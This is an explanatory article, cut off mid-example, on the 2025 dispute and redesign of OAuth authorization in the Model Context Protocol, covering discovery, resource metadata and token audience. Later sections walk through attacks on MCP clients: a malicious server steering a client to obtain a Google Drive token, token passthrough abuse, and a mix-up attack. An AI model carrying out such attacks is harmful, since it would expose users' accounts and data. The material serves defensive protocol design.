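# The dispute over OAuth in the Model Context Protocol and the 2025 redesign of its authorization rules

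## What OAuth does and what the March 2025 MCP rules required

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A revision of 26 March 2025 set rules for authorization, the process by which users permit a program to act on their behalf. The rules drew on OAuth, the standard that services such as Google and GitHub already use for this purpose. Identity specialists objected. The most visible critic was Aaron Parecki, who works at the identity company Okta and is a co-author of the current OAuth draft. He argued that issuing credentials should not be the MCP server's job. The protocol's maintainers redesigned the rules in June 2025 and changed them again in later revisions through 28 July 2026. Parts of the dispute remain open.

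### Why remote servers need authorization

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection for every data source they wanted a model to reach. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives this as the reason for a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to servers and calls their tools. The official Model Context Protocol introduction gives local files, databases, search engines and calculators as examples of what an application can reach through MCP.

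The first MCP servers ran on the user's own computer. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described how the Claude Desktop app ran the servers itself and exchanged messages with them over standard input and output, the channels that programs on one machine use to pass text to each other. This arrangement is called stdio in the MCP transport rules. A local server normally has one user, the person whose application launched it. It can read any password or key it needs from its environment, meaning settings on the same machine, and the MCP authorization tutorial accepts this method for local servers.

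A remote server, by contrast, may serve many users. The March 2025 revision introduced a new way of reaching servers over the web, and under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules the server runs as an independent process that can handle many client connections. Yijun's *In-Depth review of the MCP authorization spec (2025-03-26 edition)* points out that all users therefore share one service. If that service can open mailboxes, it must check whose mailbox each request concerns and whether the owner agreed to let the application in. The same tutorial strongly recommends authorization wherever a server handles a user's emails, documents or databases, and also where an operator needs to audit who did what.

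### How OAuth shares access without sharing a password

Suppose a user keeps her files with a storage service and wants an AI application to read them. She could give the application her password, but *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists several problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and she cannot limit that access to certain files or a set period. She can revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which also revokes access for all the others. *OAuth for MCP* (Parecki, 2025), a set of slides, also asks whether the user trusts the application not to change her password or delete her account.

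OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that gives a third-party application limited access to a web service. In October 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defined the version now in general use. OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft, combines that standard with later security advice and drops features that proved insecure. The March MCP rules cite draft 12, which Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2024) posted on 15 November 2024. The same editors had reached draft 16 by September 2026.

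OAuth distinguishes four roles. The user is the *resource owner*, and the AI application is the *client*. The *resource server* holds the files and checks access tokens. The *authorization server* obtains the user's approval and issues those tokens. Two limits on a token matter for the MCP dispute. Its *scope* is the set of named permissions it carries, such as `files:read`, which would let the application read files but not alter them. Its *audience* is the service it is meant for, here only the file service.

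The usual way to obtain a token on a user's behalf is the authorization code flow. In the file example it runs as follows:

1. The application opens the user's browser at the authorization server and passes along its own identifier, the scope it wants and a return address.
2. The authorization server logs the user in and asks whether she agrees to let this application read her files.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code, a temporary credential that should expire within ten minutes.
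4. The application sends the code directly to the authorization server.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, which the application then presents to the file service with each request.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) stops a thief who has only the code from redeeming it. The application sends a scrambled form of a new secret in step 1 and must send the secret itself in step 4, which the thief doesn't have.

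The user types her password only at the authorization server, so the application never sees it. The authorization server sends the token directly to the application, not through the browser, where other programs might pick it up. The file service isn't involved until it receives the first request with a token attached. It then has to check that the token hasn't expired, that its scope covers the request, and that it was issued for this service. The last check guards against an attack described by Hardt and colleagues, in which someone takes a token issued for one resource server and uses it at another that wrongly accepts it.

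OAuth, as Hardt and colleagues specify it, allows one server to perform both the authorization and resource roles, or two servers to split them. It also allows several resource servers to accept tokens from one authorization server. So a design that puts both roles in one program breaks no OAuth rule. The objections to the March revision concern what such a design requires of the people who build and run MCP servers.

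### The revision of 26 March 2025

Two of the OAuth roles map easily onto MCP. The MCP client is the OAuth client, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's walk-through of the protocol, and the MCP server, which holds the tools, is the resource server. The authorization server is harder to map.

Authorization was optional under the March Model Context Protocol specification. A server that supported it over the web "should" follow the rules, which in standards language is a strong recommendation that, unlike "must", allows exceptions. Local stdio servers should not follow them and should take credentials from the environment instead. The rules covered applications acting for a human user, who goes through the code flow, and applications acting for themselves, such as an agent that checks a particular shop's inventory.

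When a client without a valid token sent a request, the server had to answer with the web's standard "401 Unauthorized" code. The client then needed to find out where to send the user. For this the revision relied on an existing standard, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata* (RFC 8414; Jones, Sakimura and Bradley, 2018), which defines a file that lists an authorization server's addresses and capabilities. The revision required MCP clients to look for this file and recommended that MCP servers provide it.

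The March rules fixed where the client had to look. It took the MCP server's own address, threw away everything after the domain name, and searched at the root of what remained. The specification works through one case:

- The MCP server's address is `https://api.example.com/v1/mcp`.
- Without the path `/v1/mcp`, the "authorization base URL" is `https://api.example.com`.
- The metadata file must therefore be at `https://api.example.com/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`.

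If the client found no file there, it had to fall back on three default addresses on the same domain. It sent the user to `https://api.example.com/authorize` for approval and exchanged the resulting code for a token at `https://api.example.com/token`. It could use `https://api.example.com/register` to sign itself up as a new client, a process called dynamic client registration. Once the client had a token, it attached it to every request, even within a single session.

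This makes adding a server easy, because the user gives her application one address and the application works out the rest. Parecki sets the same goal in his slides, with no copying of keys or of several OAuth addresses, so the two sides agreed on convenience for the user.

Discarding the path also kept clients from distinguishing authorization servers that shared a host. "OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata" allows an authorization server's identifier to contain a path, such as `https://example.com/issuer1`, so that one host can carry separate servers for different customers. Under the MCP rule, two MCP servers at different paths on `api.example.com` would lead every client to the same metadata file.

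The default reading meant a good deal of work for developers. The first design principle in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". In the diagrams of the same revision, the MCP server receives the browser's authorization request, handles the user's login, and issues both the code and the token. Yijun, a developer at the identity vendor Logto, points out that most developers do not know OAuth well and may introduce security flaws when they write an authorization server themselves. Logto has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells a product that does this work, but the server's duties are still hard to reconcile with the first design principle.

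### The third-party flow

Many MCP servers stand in front of some other service. Yijun's example is a server that fetches code from a user's GitHub account and installs it on a hosting platform. For such cases the March revision offered an optional third-party flow, in which the MCP server plays two parts. Towards GitHub it is an OAuth client asking for access. Towards the MCP client it is an authorization server granting access. With GitHub as the outside service, the seven steps are:

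1. The MCP client starts an ordinary OAuth flow with the MCP server.
2. The MCP server redirects the user's browser to GitHub's authorization server.
3. The user approves the request there.
4. GitHub's authorization server sends the browser back to the MCP server with an authorization code.
5. The MCP server exchanges that code for a GitHub access token.
6. The MCP server generates an access token of its own and binds it to the GitHub session.
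7. The MCP server completes the flow from step 1: it sends the MCP client an authorization code, and the client exchanges this for the MCP server's token.

One authorization code flow runs inside another, and each produces a token. The GitHub token stays with the MCP server, which uses it to fetch the code. The MCP client receives only the token from step 6, which the MCP server issued for access to itself. Because the GitHub token does not pass between client and server, criticism of MCP servers that pass on other services' tokens does not apply to the flow as written.

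The Model Context Protocol rules required a server that used this flow to keep a secure record of which outside token belonged to which of its own tokens, and to check that the outside token was still valid before accepting the matching one. The server also had to handle expiry and renewal, and to store the outside credentials safely. A popular MCP server would hold live tokens for the accounts of all its users, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

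Yijun finds the flow sensible for the GitHub case, because the user has one identity at the MCP server and another at GitHub. It fits less well where a company already has an authorization server and wants its staff to reach an internal MCP server with their usual login. The company's authorization server could simply issue the token, but the third-party flow requires the MCP server to issue its own, so the developer still has to run an authorization server even though the login happens elsewhere. Yijun guesses that the designers feared leaks or abuse if MCP clients received third-party tokens directly.

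### A separate service on the same domain

Read literally, the March rules did not require each MCP server to be its own authorization server. According to a note beside the main example, the example assumes a combined server, but the authorization server "may be deployed as its own distinct service". Under the discovery rule, however, a client could learn of such a service only through the MCP server's own domain.

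Suppose a company's authorization server is at `auth.example.com` and its MCP server is at `api.example.com/v1/mcp`. The client looks for metadata only at `api.example.com`. Copying the company's existing metadata file there would not work under RFC 8414. Every metadata file names an *issuer*, the address that identifies the authorization server, and RFC 8414 says the client must not use the data unless the issuer is identical to the identifier from which the client built the file's address. The copied file would name `https://auth.example.com`, but the client would expect `https://api.example.com`. Without this check, an attacker could impersonate a trusted server by publishing a file that bears its name but lists the attacker's own addresses.

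The company could still use a separate authorization server, because RFC 8414 does not require the approval and token addresses in the file to share the issuer's domain. It could publish a file at `api.example.com` that names `https://api.example.com` as issuer and lists addresses at `auth.example.com`. It could also let the MCP server redirect or relay authorization requests to another server, which Yijun considers compatible with the protocol and no different from the client's point of view. In both arrangements, the separate server has to operate under the MCP server's name, so one that serves twenty MCP servers on twenty domains would need twenty names. Draft 16 of OAuth 2.1 makes this more awkward by requiring the authorization server to return its issuer identifier with the code, so that clients can detect a mix-up between servers.

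One sentence in the March revision allowed an alternative to MCP servers issuing their own tokens, so the common description that it made every server do so is slightly too strong. The description does match the design the text laid out, because the diagrams, default addresses and third-party flow all had the MCP server issuing tokens, and the text included no mechanism for the alternative. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification provides one, since MCP servers now advertise their authorization servers in their own metadata files.

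The March text also has no explicit rule on audience. It required MCP servers to validate tokens as described in Section 5.2 of the OAuth 2.1 draft, and to follow OAuth 2.1's security best practices in general. In draft 16, that section requires a resource server to check that a token "is authorized to access the requested resource". A careful developer might infer an audience check from this, but the explicit rule that a resource server must refuse a token meant for a different one appears only in the draft's security considerations. An MCP server that accepts only tokens it issued itself doesn't need this rule, but one that relies on a company-wide authorization server does, because tokens for the payroll system and tokens for the MCP server then come from the same issuer.

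## Separating the authorization server from the MCP server

Reviewers asked for a separate authorization server before the March rules existed. The maintainers keep the specification on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change in a "pull request" and comment on other people's proposals. In December 2024 a contributor with the account name k6l3 (2024) proposed a first authorization scheme, and Jared Hanson commented with a suggestion to use the OAuth servers that services already ran. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who posts as dsp-ant (2025), opened a replacement on 8 January 2025 and merged it into the specification on 29 January. Hanson reviewed the replacement too and recommended treating the MCP server as an OAuth resource server. He added that one program could still be both the resource server and the authorization server, but that the protocol shouldn't require it.

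### The case for the March design

One reason for putting the MCP server in the middle came up in the same review. A server that reads from GitHub holds an identifier and a secret that GitHub issued to the server's developer. If the MCP client ran the OAuth exchange with GitHub itself, it might need that secret, which the server can't share. The reviewer allenporter took this to be the main requirement behind the proposal. Hanson agreed that the secret must stay with the server, but he wanted two independent OAuth exchanges, one between the client and the MCP server's authorization server and another with GitHub, with no tokens or secrets passing between them.

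The better argument for the March design was that a client needed only the server's address to get started. Willison (2025) quotes Kenton Varda, an engineer at the hosting company Cloudflare, on why this matters for AI agents. OAuth had always relied on developers knowing which service their program would talk to, so that they could arrange access in advance. An agent's developer doesn't know which MCP servers users will add. The March rules fixed every OAuth address relative to the server's own domain, so a client could connect to a server its developer had never heard of.

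The fixed location also kept the client on a domain the user had chosen. Once an MCP server can specify any authorization server, a malicious MCP server can specify one that belongs to someone else. This risk worried reviewers, and one suggested limiting clients by default to authorization servers on the MCP server's own domain.

Ready-made code could reduce the burden on developers. Cloudflare, which had an interest in attracting MCP servers to its platform, offered a library that let servers hosted there run the third-party flow and issue their own tokens. The library made the March design practical for small teams.

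### What developers objected to

Den Delimarsky of Microsoft ran into the limits of the March rules while building prototypes that used GitHub and Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. In *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, on his site den.dev, he raised the same worry as Yijun about developers without security training, and saw no reason they should have to write their own OAuth service.

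He traced his proposal to two public requests, called issues, in the specification's GitHub repository. Issue 205 was a request to treat the MCP server as a resource server rather than an authorization server. Issue 195 was a request for clients to support `WWW-Authenticate`, a standard response header that web servers use to tell clients how to gain access. Clients would then no longer depend only on a metadata file at the MCP server.

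A library answers only part of this objection. It saves a developer from writing the token code, but the operator still has to run the service, store its records and keep it patched. It also does little for a company that already has an authorization server. *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, a post by the software vendor Solo.io, argues that the biggest problem with the early rules is that enterprises treat backend systems as resources and do not expect them to issue tokens. Solo.io sells to such enterprises, but Hanson, who was not offering a product in the discussion, had made much the same point in January.

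### Parecki's "Let's fix OAuth in MCP"

*Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025), published on 3 April, begins by granting that "the MCP server is going to need its own auth server" and adds that this is not as bad as it sounds. By "its own", Parecki meant a server that issues tokens for that MCP server. It could be part of the same program or a separate service, including a commercial product. People often summarise his position as nearly the opposite, a demand that MCP servers have no authorization server.

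He called the authorization server a "token factory". The resource server only has to check the tokens. Many large consumer services combine the two servers, and he did not object to that. He thought the confusion came from the specification's diagrams, which showed the MCP server handling authorization itself, and that very little of the text needed to change.

Parecki wanted to change discovery, the steps by which a client finds out where to send the user. He blamed the March discovery rule for forcing the MCP server to be an authorization server as well. He called the aim of starting from one address "a great design goal" but argued that another standard could meet it without combining the two roles.

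That standard was Protected Resource Metadata, which defines a file that describes a resource server and lists the authorization servers it works with. Under Parecki's plan, the client would fetch this file from the MCP server, read the name of the authorization server, fetch that server's metadata, and continue with an ordinary OAuth flow. Parecki had a stake in the proposal because he wrote the standard with Michael Jones and Phil Hunt. The draft dated from 2016, but the OAuth working group adopted it only in 2023, after he had presented the need for clients to start from a resource server's address, as MCP clients also had to do.

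#### Why he opposed tokens straight from a company login

Some developers wanted to go further and drop the MCP server's authorization server. The company's identity provider, the service that logs its staff in, would issue a token, and the MCP server would check it. Parecki objected that this "conflate[s] the OAuth roles in an awkward way" and creates undesirable relationships between the parties. He did not specify those relationships there, but he gave two reasons later in the post.

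He wanted each MCP authorization server to issue tokens that only its MCP server would need to check, in line with existing OAuth security advice to restrict a token to one resource server. He wrote that giving an MCP client a token that also works on the service's regular API would be a bad idea. A general token from a company's identity provider could have the same problem if several systems accept it.

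His other reason is that logging in and granting access are separate acts. An identity provider can verify a user's identity, but the authorization server must still get her consent for the application to use the MCP server. It can send her to the identity provider to log in and then request her consent itself, so companies can keep their single sign-on without the MCP server having to accept the identity provider's tokens.

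The objection is weaker when the identity provider can issue a token restricted to one MCP server and ask for the user's approval. The identity provider then acts as the MCP server's authorization server, and the roles are separate, as Parecki wanted.

#### The PayPal example

Parecki showed how little an authorization server needs to contain by describing the one PayPal had recently launched with its MCP server. PayPal's regular API already had an authorization server, which sent users to `www.paypal.com/signin/authorize` for approval. The company set up two new addresses for MCP, `mcp.paypal.com/authorize` and `mcp.paypal.com/token`.

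When an MCP client sends a user to the MCP authorization server, the server immediately redirects her browser to PayPal's usual approval page, where she logs in and gives her consent. The client doesn't detect this extra step. PayPal could therefore leave passwords, accounts and login screens with its existing system.

Contrary to the complaint that every MCP server must manage users, the example shows that a separate service can do it, though PayPal still runs that service, which handles authorization requests and issues tokens for MCP. The two addresses exactly match the defaults in the March rules, so PayPal didn't need the new discovery method to build this setup. The method was necessary for a company that wanted to put its authorization server on another domain, under that domain's own name.

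### Delimarsky's proposal of 7 April

Four days after Parecki's post, Delimarsky opened pull request 284, *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* (localden, 2025), under his GitHub name. He credited many contributors, including Parecki. The proposal made outside identity providers the default, or "golden path", instead of having each developer write an OAuth service. It also left the PKCE exchange entirely to the client. Delimarsky had tested the idea in prototypes but had no production code, and he warned that people who had built on the March rules might need to change their clients and servers.

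Parecki and Delimarsky both wanted the MCP server to act as a resource server, but they differed on which authorization server it should use. Parecki pictured one dedicated to the MCP server, with the company's login system behind it. Delimarsky's default sent the client directly to an established provider, which would save the developer more work but depend more on how that provider issues tokens.

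They also chose different means of discovery. Delimarsky proposed putting the information in the `WWW-Authenticate` header that the server sends when it refuses a request, as requested in issue 195. In an example from the discussion, the header itself listed the token issuer and the permissions to request. At the end of the proposal, he raised Protected Resource Metadata as an open question and credited it to Parecki. He thought it might fit better with the rest of OAuth but hesitated because it was still a draft.

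The two methods turned out to be compatible, because the header could link to the metadata file and the file could list the authorization servers. Parecki's post had already mentioned putting the link in the header, which would require an extra request. One reviewer of pull request 284, ciamshrek, had built a version on the draft standard and argued that following its vocabulary would let developers reuse tools written for other OAuth clients. The file's format doesn't depend on who runs the authorization servers, so a dedicated one like PayPal's and a commercial identity service can appear in the same field.

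The maintainers then split the large proposal into smaller steps. On 23 April Soria Parra reported that pull request 338 had "landed" that day, and closed 284 in its favour. He left security advice and a fuller discussion of client registration for later. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (2025) was also published on 23 April, as RFC 9728. This settled the concern about relying on a draft that Delimarsky had raised about two weeks earlier. Jones noted on his blog, self-issued (2025), that the document had taken eight years and eight months from first draft to publication, longer than any other he had worked on.

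The new text became part of an official MCP revision on 18 June 2025. According to the revision's changelog, pull request 338 classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and added the metadata file.

### The discovery sequence adopted in June

Take again the company whose authorization server is at `auth.example.com` and whose MCP server is at `api.example.com/v1/mcp`. Under the June Model Context Protocol rules, a new client reaches the MCP server in five steps:

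1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server answers "401 Unauthorized" and adds a `WWW-Authenticate` header, which gives the address of its Protected Resource Metadata file.
2. The client fetches this file. Its `resource` entry is `https://api.example.com/v1/mcp`, and its `authorization_servers` entry lists `https://auth.example.com`.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's metadata from `auth.example.com` and finds there the addresses for approval and for tokens.
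4. The client opens the user's browser at the approval address. She logs in and agrees, and the authorization server sends back a code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and repeats its first request with the token attached. The MCP server checks the token and responds.

Before step 4, the client also needs an identifier that the authorization server recognises. In steps 4 and 5, the client must state which MCP server the token is for.

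The user still supplies only one address, and the sequence still begins with a 401 response. The differences from March lie in what follows:

| | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the MCP server must send with a 401 | Nothing about discovery | The address of its resource metadata |
| Where the client looks next | The root of the MCP server's domain | The file named in the header |
| Where the authorization server's metadata is | On the MCP server's domain | Wherever the authorization server is |
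| If that metadata is missing | The client tries three default addresses | No default addresses; metadata is compulsory |

The new sequence adds one request, for the resource metadata, but the company no longer has to run its authorization server under the MCP server's name. The client builds the address of the authorization server's metadata from `https://auth.example.com`, and the file there lists the same issuer, so the identity check in RFC 8414 succeeds. Twenty MCP servers on twenty domains can all list the same authorization server. Two MCP servers on the same domain can list different ones, since each can have its own resource metadata file.

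RFC 9728 adds a similar check for the new file. A reviewer of pull request 284 quoted the rule that if a client found the file through the header, the `resource` value must be identical to the address the client used for its request, or the client must discard the data. A server therefore can't pass off another server's file as its own. However, the check doesn't establish that the listed authorization server agreed to serve this MCP server, and the reviewers' worry about dishonest servers concerns this gap.

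A resource file can list more than one authorization server, and the June rules left the choice among them to the client. The rules did not specify how an MCP server should use the list, but referred developers to RFC 9728.

#### Later adjustments

The June text required the header in every 401 response, whereas RFC 9728, the standard it relied on, only permits it. On 16 July, *Align OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata with RFC 9728* (sunishsheth2009, 2025) proposed recommending the header instead and having clients look for the file at a standard location when the header is absent. Operators who run many servers centrally had found the header difficult to add everywhere. According to the Model Context Protocol page for the proposal, the change moves work to client developers, who must now support both routes. The proposal still recommends the header because a server can also use it later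 to ask for additional permissions.

The maintainers accepted the proposal, and the November 2025 revision allows either route. They have kept the metadata file itself compulsory, including in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision.

Reviewers of pull request 284 also disagreed about the metadata in step 3. Many identity providers publish this metadata in the format of OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. One reviewer wanted clients to start from that format, and another replied that a client requesting only access should use the OAuth format. The June text required the OAuth format. In the current Model Context Protocol tutorial, clients can try either format, which suits companies whose existing provider offers only the OpenID one.

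Existing servers and libraries took time to adopt the revision. Emilio-Insight reported that a client library failed to connect to Atlassian's remote MCP server because the server's 401 response contained no link to resource metadata. Atlassian still published its authorization details at the March location, but the library did not check there directly. A Go library gained support for the header only when sd2k (2025) proposed it on 19 November, five months after the revision. sd2k noted that the old assumption that the metadata is at the server's own base address was not always true.

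### What stayed allowed and what work remained

In a note on the June revision, Parecki (2025) wrote that a "dedicated Authorization Server separate from the MCP Server" now logs users in and issues tokens. This is slightly stronger than the specification, under which the authorization server "may be hosted with the resource server or a separate entity". A single company, or even a single program, may still perform both roles, provided the MCP server publishes the metadata file and the client can treat the two as distinct.

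Some products still combine the two servers. Better Auth's *MCP* documentation describes a plugin that turns one application into both an authorization server and a protected resource, and Cloudflare was still offering its provider library in August 2026. In *Add native OAuth 2.1 authorization server*, a June 2026 pull request to MCP's own PHP library, wachterjohannes proposed code that would let an MCP server register clients, approve users and issue tokens without an outside provider. The pull request was closed. In reply, soyuka, in *Scope OAuth to resource server, not authorization server*, proposed a written decision that the library would never issue tokens, which maintainers could cite when declining the "recurring" requests for such a feature. The decision would apply only to that library, since the protocol allows the combined design.

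Developers who use an outside authorization server have less work, but they must still publish the metadata file, refuse unauthorized requests in the required way and check every token. They also need a provider that will accept MCP clients it has never seen. In *The New MCP Authorization Specification*, published on den.dev the day after the April merge, Delimarsky asked whether developers could now delegate everything and answered "Almost!" If the provider doesn't offer automatic registration, the client needs an identifier arranged in advance. The MCP server could register clients itself, but he conceded that its developer would then be building part of an authorization server again.

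The June rules also dropped the third-party flow. A server that stands in front of a service such as GitHub may still act as that service's OAuth client and obtain a separate token from it, but the text doesn't specify how to involve the user. In the review of pull request 284, Delimarsky had argued that protecting an MCP server and giving it access to other services were "two different concepts", much as Hanson had in January. Developers still needed to do both. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) looked at the official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers that November. The configurations he found gave each server a fixed credential at start-up, so one running copy could act for only one identity. He also complained that the maintainers had taken no action on issue 195, which sixteen developers had supported. In fact, the June revision had adopted the response header the issue asked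 for, but not its other request, that clients be allowed to pass tokens for outside services directly to the MCP server.

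## Tokens for one server and the ban on token passthrough

Letting an MCP server name any authorization server gave dishonest servers a new opportunity for abuse. In the review of pull request 284, Nate Barbettini questioned a draft rule that would require clients to use resource indicators. Clients use this request parameter, defined in RFC 8707, to tell the authorization server which service the requested token is for. OAuth 2.1 makes it optional, and Barbettini noted that many authorization servers did not support it. Delimarsky, posting as localden, defended the rule by citing an attack that another contributor, will-bartlett, had described elsewhere.

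In this scenario, a user has connected her AI application to a Google MCP server and to an unofficial Spotify server at `spotify-notofficial.example.com`, which belongs to an attacker. The attack runs as follows:

1. The MCP client sends a request to the Spotify server. The server answers "401 Unauthorized", names `accounts.google.com` as its authorization server and asks for the scope `drive.files.read`.
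2. The client opens Google's approval page, and the user agrees to let the application read her Drive files.
3. Google issues a Drive token to the client.
4. The client sends the token to the Spotify server, whose owner can now read her files.

The approval page is genuine, and Google can't tell from an ordinary OAuth request that a Spotify server is involved. If the client adds a resource indicator with the Spotify server's address, Google can refuse the request because that server has no reason to access Drive.

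The other safeguards in the new design don't stop this attack. The Spotify server's metadata file passes the address check in RFC 9728 because the address it lists is the server's own. The June rules also require clients to send an MCP server only tokens issued by that server's authorization server, but the Spotify server has named Google as its authorization server, so the rule allows a Google token. Only Google, the client or the user can catch the mismatch.

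### Authorization servers that ignore the parameter

A reviewer objected that many authorization servers would ignore a parameter they didn't recognise, see a valid scope and "happily return the authorization code". A client can't check in advance whether a server supports the parameter, because RFC 8707 defines no metadata entry for declaring support. Participants also discussed a stricter rule that would require authorization servers to reject unknown resources with an error. MCP's maintainers could write such a rule, but they didn't control the authorization servers that Google and other companies already ran.

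One reviewer suggested that, by default, clients should use only authorization servers with the same origin as the MCP server. The idea came from web browsers, whose same-origin policy keeps a page on one site from reading data on another. The user or her company would have to approve any other authorization server. Without that approval, the Spotify server could not have sent the client to Google. One participant replied that the rule suited PayPal, which runs both servers, but not a developer who relies on an outside identity provider such as Okta.

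The reply is slightly overstated, since a company could have approved Okta once for all its staff. But the rule would have brought back much of the March restriction. Browsers treat `auth.example.com` and `api.example.com` as different origins, so even a company that kept both servers on its own domain would have needed an exception.

Barbettini suggested that the client could instead show the user which authorization server an MCP server requested. Delimarsky liked this and sketched an example prompt, in which the Spotify server was trying to log in through Google with permission to read Drive files. The client would remember the user's answer and ask again only if the authorization server or the scopes changed. This approach would work with any authorization server, but it relied on users reading the prompt. The June revision adopted neither the prompt nor the same-origin rule.

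### What the June 2025 revision requires

Model Context Protocol set three requirements in June:

- A client must include the `resource` parameter both when it asks for the user's approval and when it exchanges the code for a token. The parameter must give the MCP server's address, and the client must send it even to an authorization server that doesn't support it.
- An MCP server must check that each token was issued for it, and answer "401 Unauthorized" if not.
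- An MCP server must not accept or forward any other token.

In the intended flow, the authorization server copies the requested address into the token's audience, and the MCP server looks for its own address there. The specification now states this audience rule explicitly, which it did not do in March. It also lets a server "otherwise verify" that it is the intended recipient, so authorization servers can restrict tokens by some other method.

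If an authorization server ignores the parameter and has no such method, an MCP server that relies on it cannot confirm that a token is meant for it, so it must either reject every token or break the rule. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still says that resource indicators bind tokens to a service only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". A developer who wants to follow the rules therefore has to choose a provider that can restrict its tokens to a specific server.

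### Two tokens or one

The ban on forwarding matters most for MCP servers that stand in front of another service. Suppose an MCP server at `mcp.example.com` schedules meetings, and an outside calendar service holds the user's appointments. Under the June rules, there are two tokens:

1. The client requests a token for `https://mcp.example.com`, and the MCP server's authorization server issues it.
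2. The client uses this token to ask for a free hour on Tuesday. The MCP server checks the token's audience, expiry and scope.
3. If the MCP server has no calendar token for this user yet, it acts as an OAuth client itself. It arranges for her to visit the calendar service's authorization server, and she approves the access there.
4. The MCP server receives a calendar token, uses it to look up her appointments and sends the free hour to the client.

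With *token passthrough*, the client gets a calendar token and sends it to the MCP server, which attaches the same token to its own request to the calendar service. The developer has less to build because the server doesn't need an OAuth client or a way to store users' tokens.

| | Two tokens | Passthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Token the client holds | Works only at the MCP server | Works at the calendar service |
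| Tokens the MCP server stores | A calendar token for each user | None |
| Program to which the calendar service issued the token | The MCP server | The AI application |
| What someone who steals the client's token can use | The MCP server's tools | The calendar itself |

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) calls token passthrough an "anti-pattern", and the current version lists several harms.

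One risk of token passthrough is that clients can bypass the MCP server's controls. For example, an MCP server for a calendar service might let clients read appointments but not delete them, or limit their hourly requests. A client with its own calendar token can avoid both limits by going directly to the calendar service.

Passthrough also makes logs misleading. The MCP server may be unable to read a token that another company issued, and then it can't tell which client is calling. The calendar service's log may attribute the MCP server's requests to a different program. An investigator would have trouble reconstructing who did what.

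The guidance also warns that if several services accept the same token without proper checks, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through an MCP server that doesn't check tokens properly. An audience check at each service would greatly reduce both risks, even if the MCP server forwarded tokens. The problems with controls and logs would remain, because they arise from the client holding a calendar token.

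### The case for passthrough

Pull request 284 originally barred MCP clients from holding tokens for the services behind an MCP server. The reviewer johnlanni, who worked on the MCP hosting service Higress, asked for a weaker rule that left the choice to the user. Higress hosted servers for programs sold on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace. Users had to subscribe there, obtain a token and store it with Higress. He argued that many people trust a hosting company less than they trust the application on their own computer, and that a token kept locally can't leak if someone hacks the host's database. He conceded that his own company's storage was less secure than passing the token along.

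Delimarsky replied with his distinction between protecting an MCP server and giving it access to other services. That distinction justifies requiring a proper access token for the MCP server, but it doesn't answer johnlanni's question about where to keep the token for the other services.

The risk johnlanni described is real. With passthrough, an attacker who controls the host can capture the tokens that users send during that time, but won't find a database of everyone's tokens. This is a reason to let the client keep the calendar token, but not to accept that token as proof that the client may use the MCP server, because the client could send a separate token for each purpose.

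In November 2025, peteski22 proposed something close to this, an optional field in MCP requests for a credential meant for the service behind the server. He also defended "validated passthrough", in which the server checks a token's issuer, expiry and audience before forwarding it, as he said products such as AWS API Gateway and Envoy do. The rules forbid this despite the checks, because the token's audience in his example is the service behind the MCP server, not the MCP server itself. They also forbid the separate field, since clients may not send an MCP server tokens from any authorization server but its own.

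He also asked why anyone would trust an MCP server with a user's data but not with her token. Unlike the data from a single request, a token lets its holder make new requests until it expires. This difference doesn't favour the official rules, though, because the MCP server also holds a calendar token under the two-token design. The better argument for the rules is that they let the MCP server control what clients can do.

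He objected most strongly to step 3 of the calendar example. In the November 2025 revision, the maintainers added a standard way for a server to send the user a link to log in to another service. But scheduled jobs have no user to open a browser, and many companies block their internal servers from reaching outside login pages. He predicted that developers would keep using fixed credentials, as the official servers he had examined did.

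Companies can avoid some of this work without passthrough. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a central gateway in front of dozens of MCP servers. Once an employee has logged in, the gateway can exchange her login token for one that works at the service she needs, without sending her back to a browser. The gateway keeps the new token and gives her application only a session identifier. Scheduled jobs run under service accounts, whose credentials the company installs in the gateway beforehand. The MCP servers only verify tokens, including each token's audience, using a shared library.

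The gateway addresses much of peteski22's complaint for companies that can afford to run one. However, this account comes from the gateway's builders, who report no security measurements. The gateway also gathers many credentials in one place, a risk that a company may accept more readily in its own gateway than at an outside host.

### Confusing one authorization server with another

Separate authorization servers also expose clients to *mix-up attacks*, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another. According to the RFC Editor's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, academic researchers first described these attacks in work on single sign-on and OAuth. A client is vulnerable if it uses several authorization servers and has them all return the user to the same address, as MCP clients commonly do.

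Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* illustrates the attack with an application called SmartHome and an MCP server for feeding pets. The MCP server lists two authorization servers, an honest one at `auth.guineapig.com` and a malicious one at `auth.cat.com`.

1. SmartHome picks the cat's server and sends the user's browser there.
2. The cat's server immediately redirects the browser to the guinea pig's server, with a request that appears to come from SmartHome.
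3. The user sees a genuine approval page and agrees. The guinea pig's server sends a code to SmartHome's usual return address.
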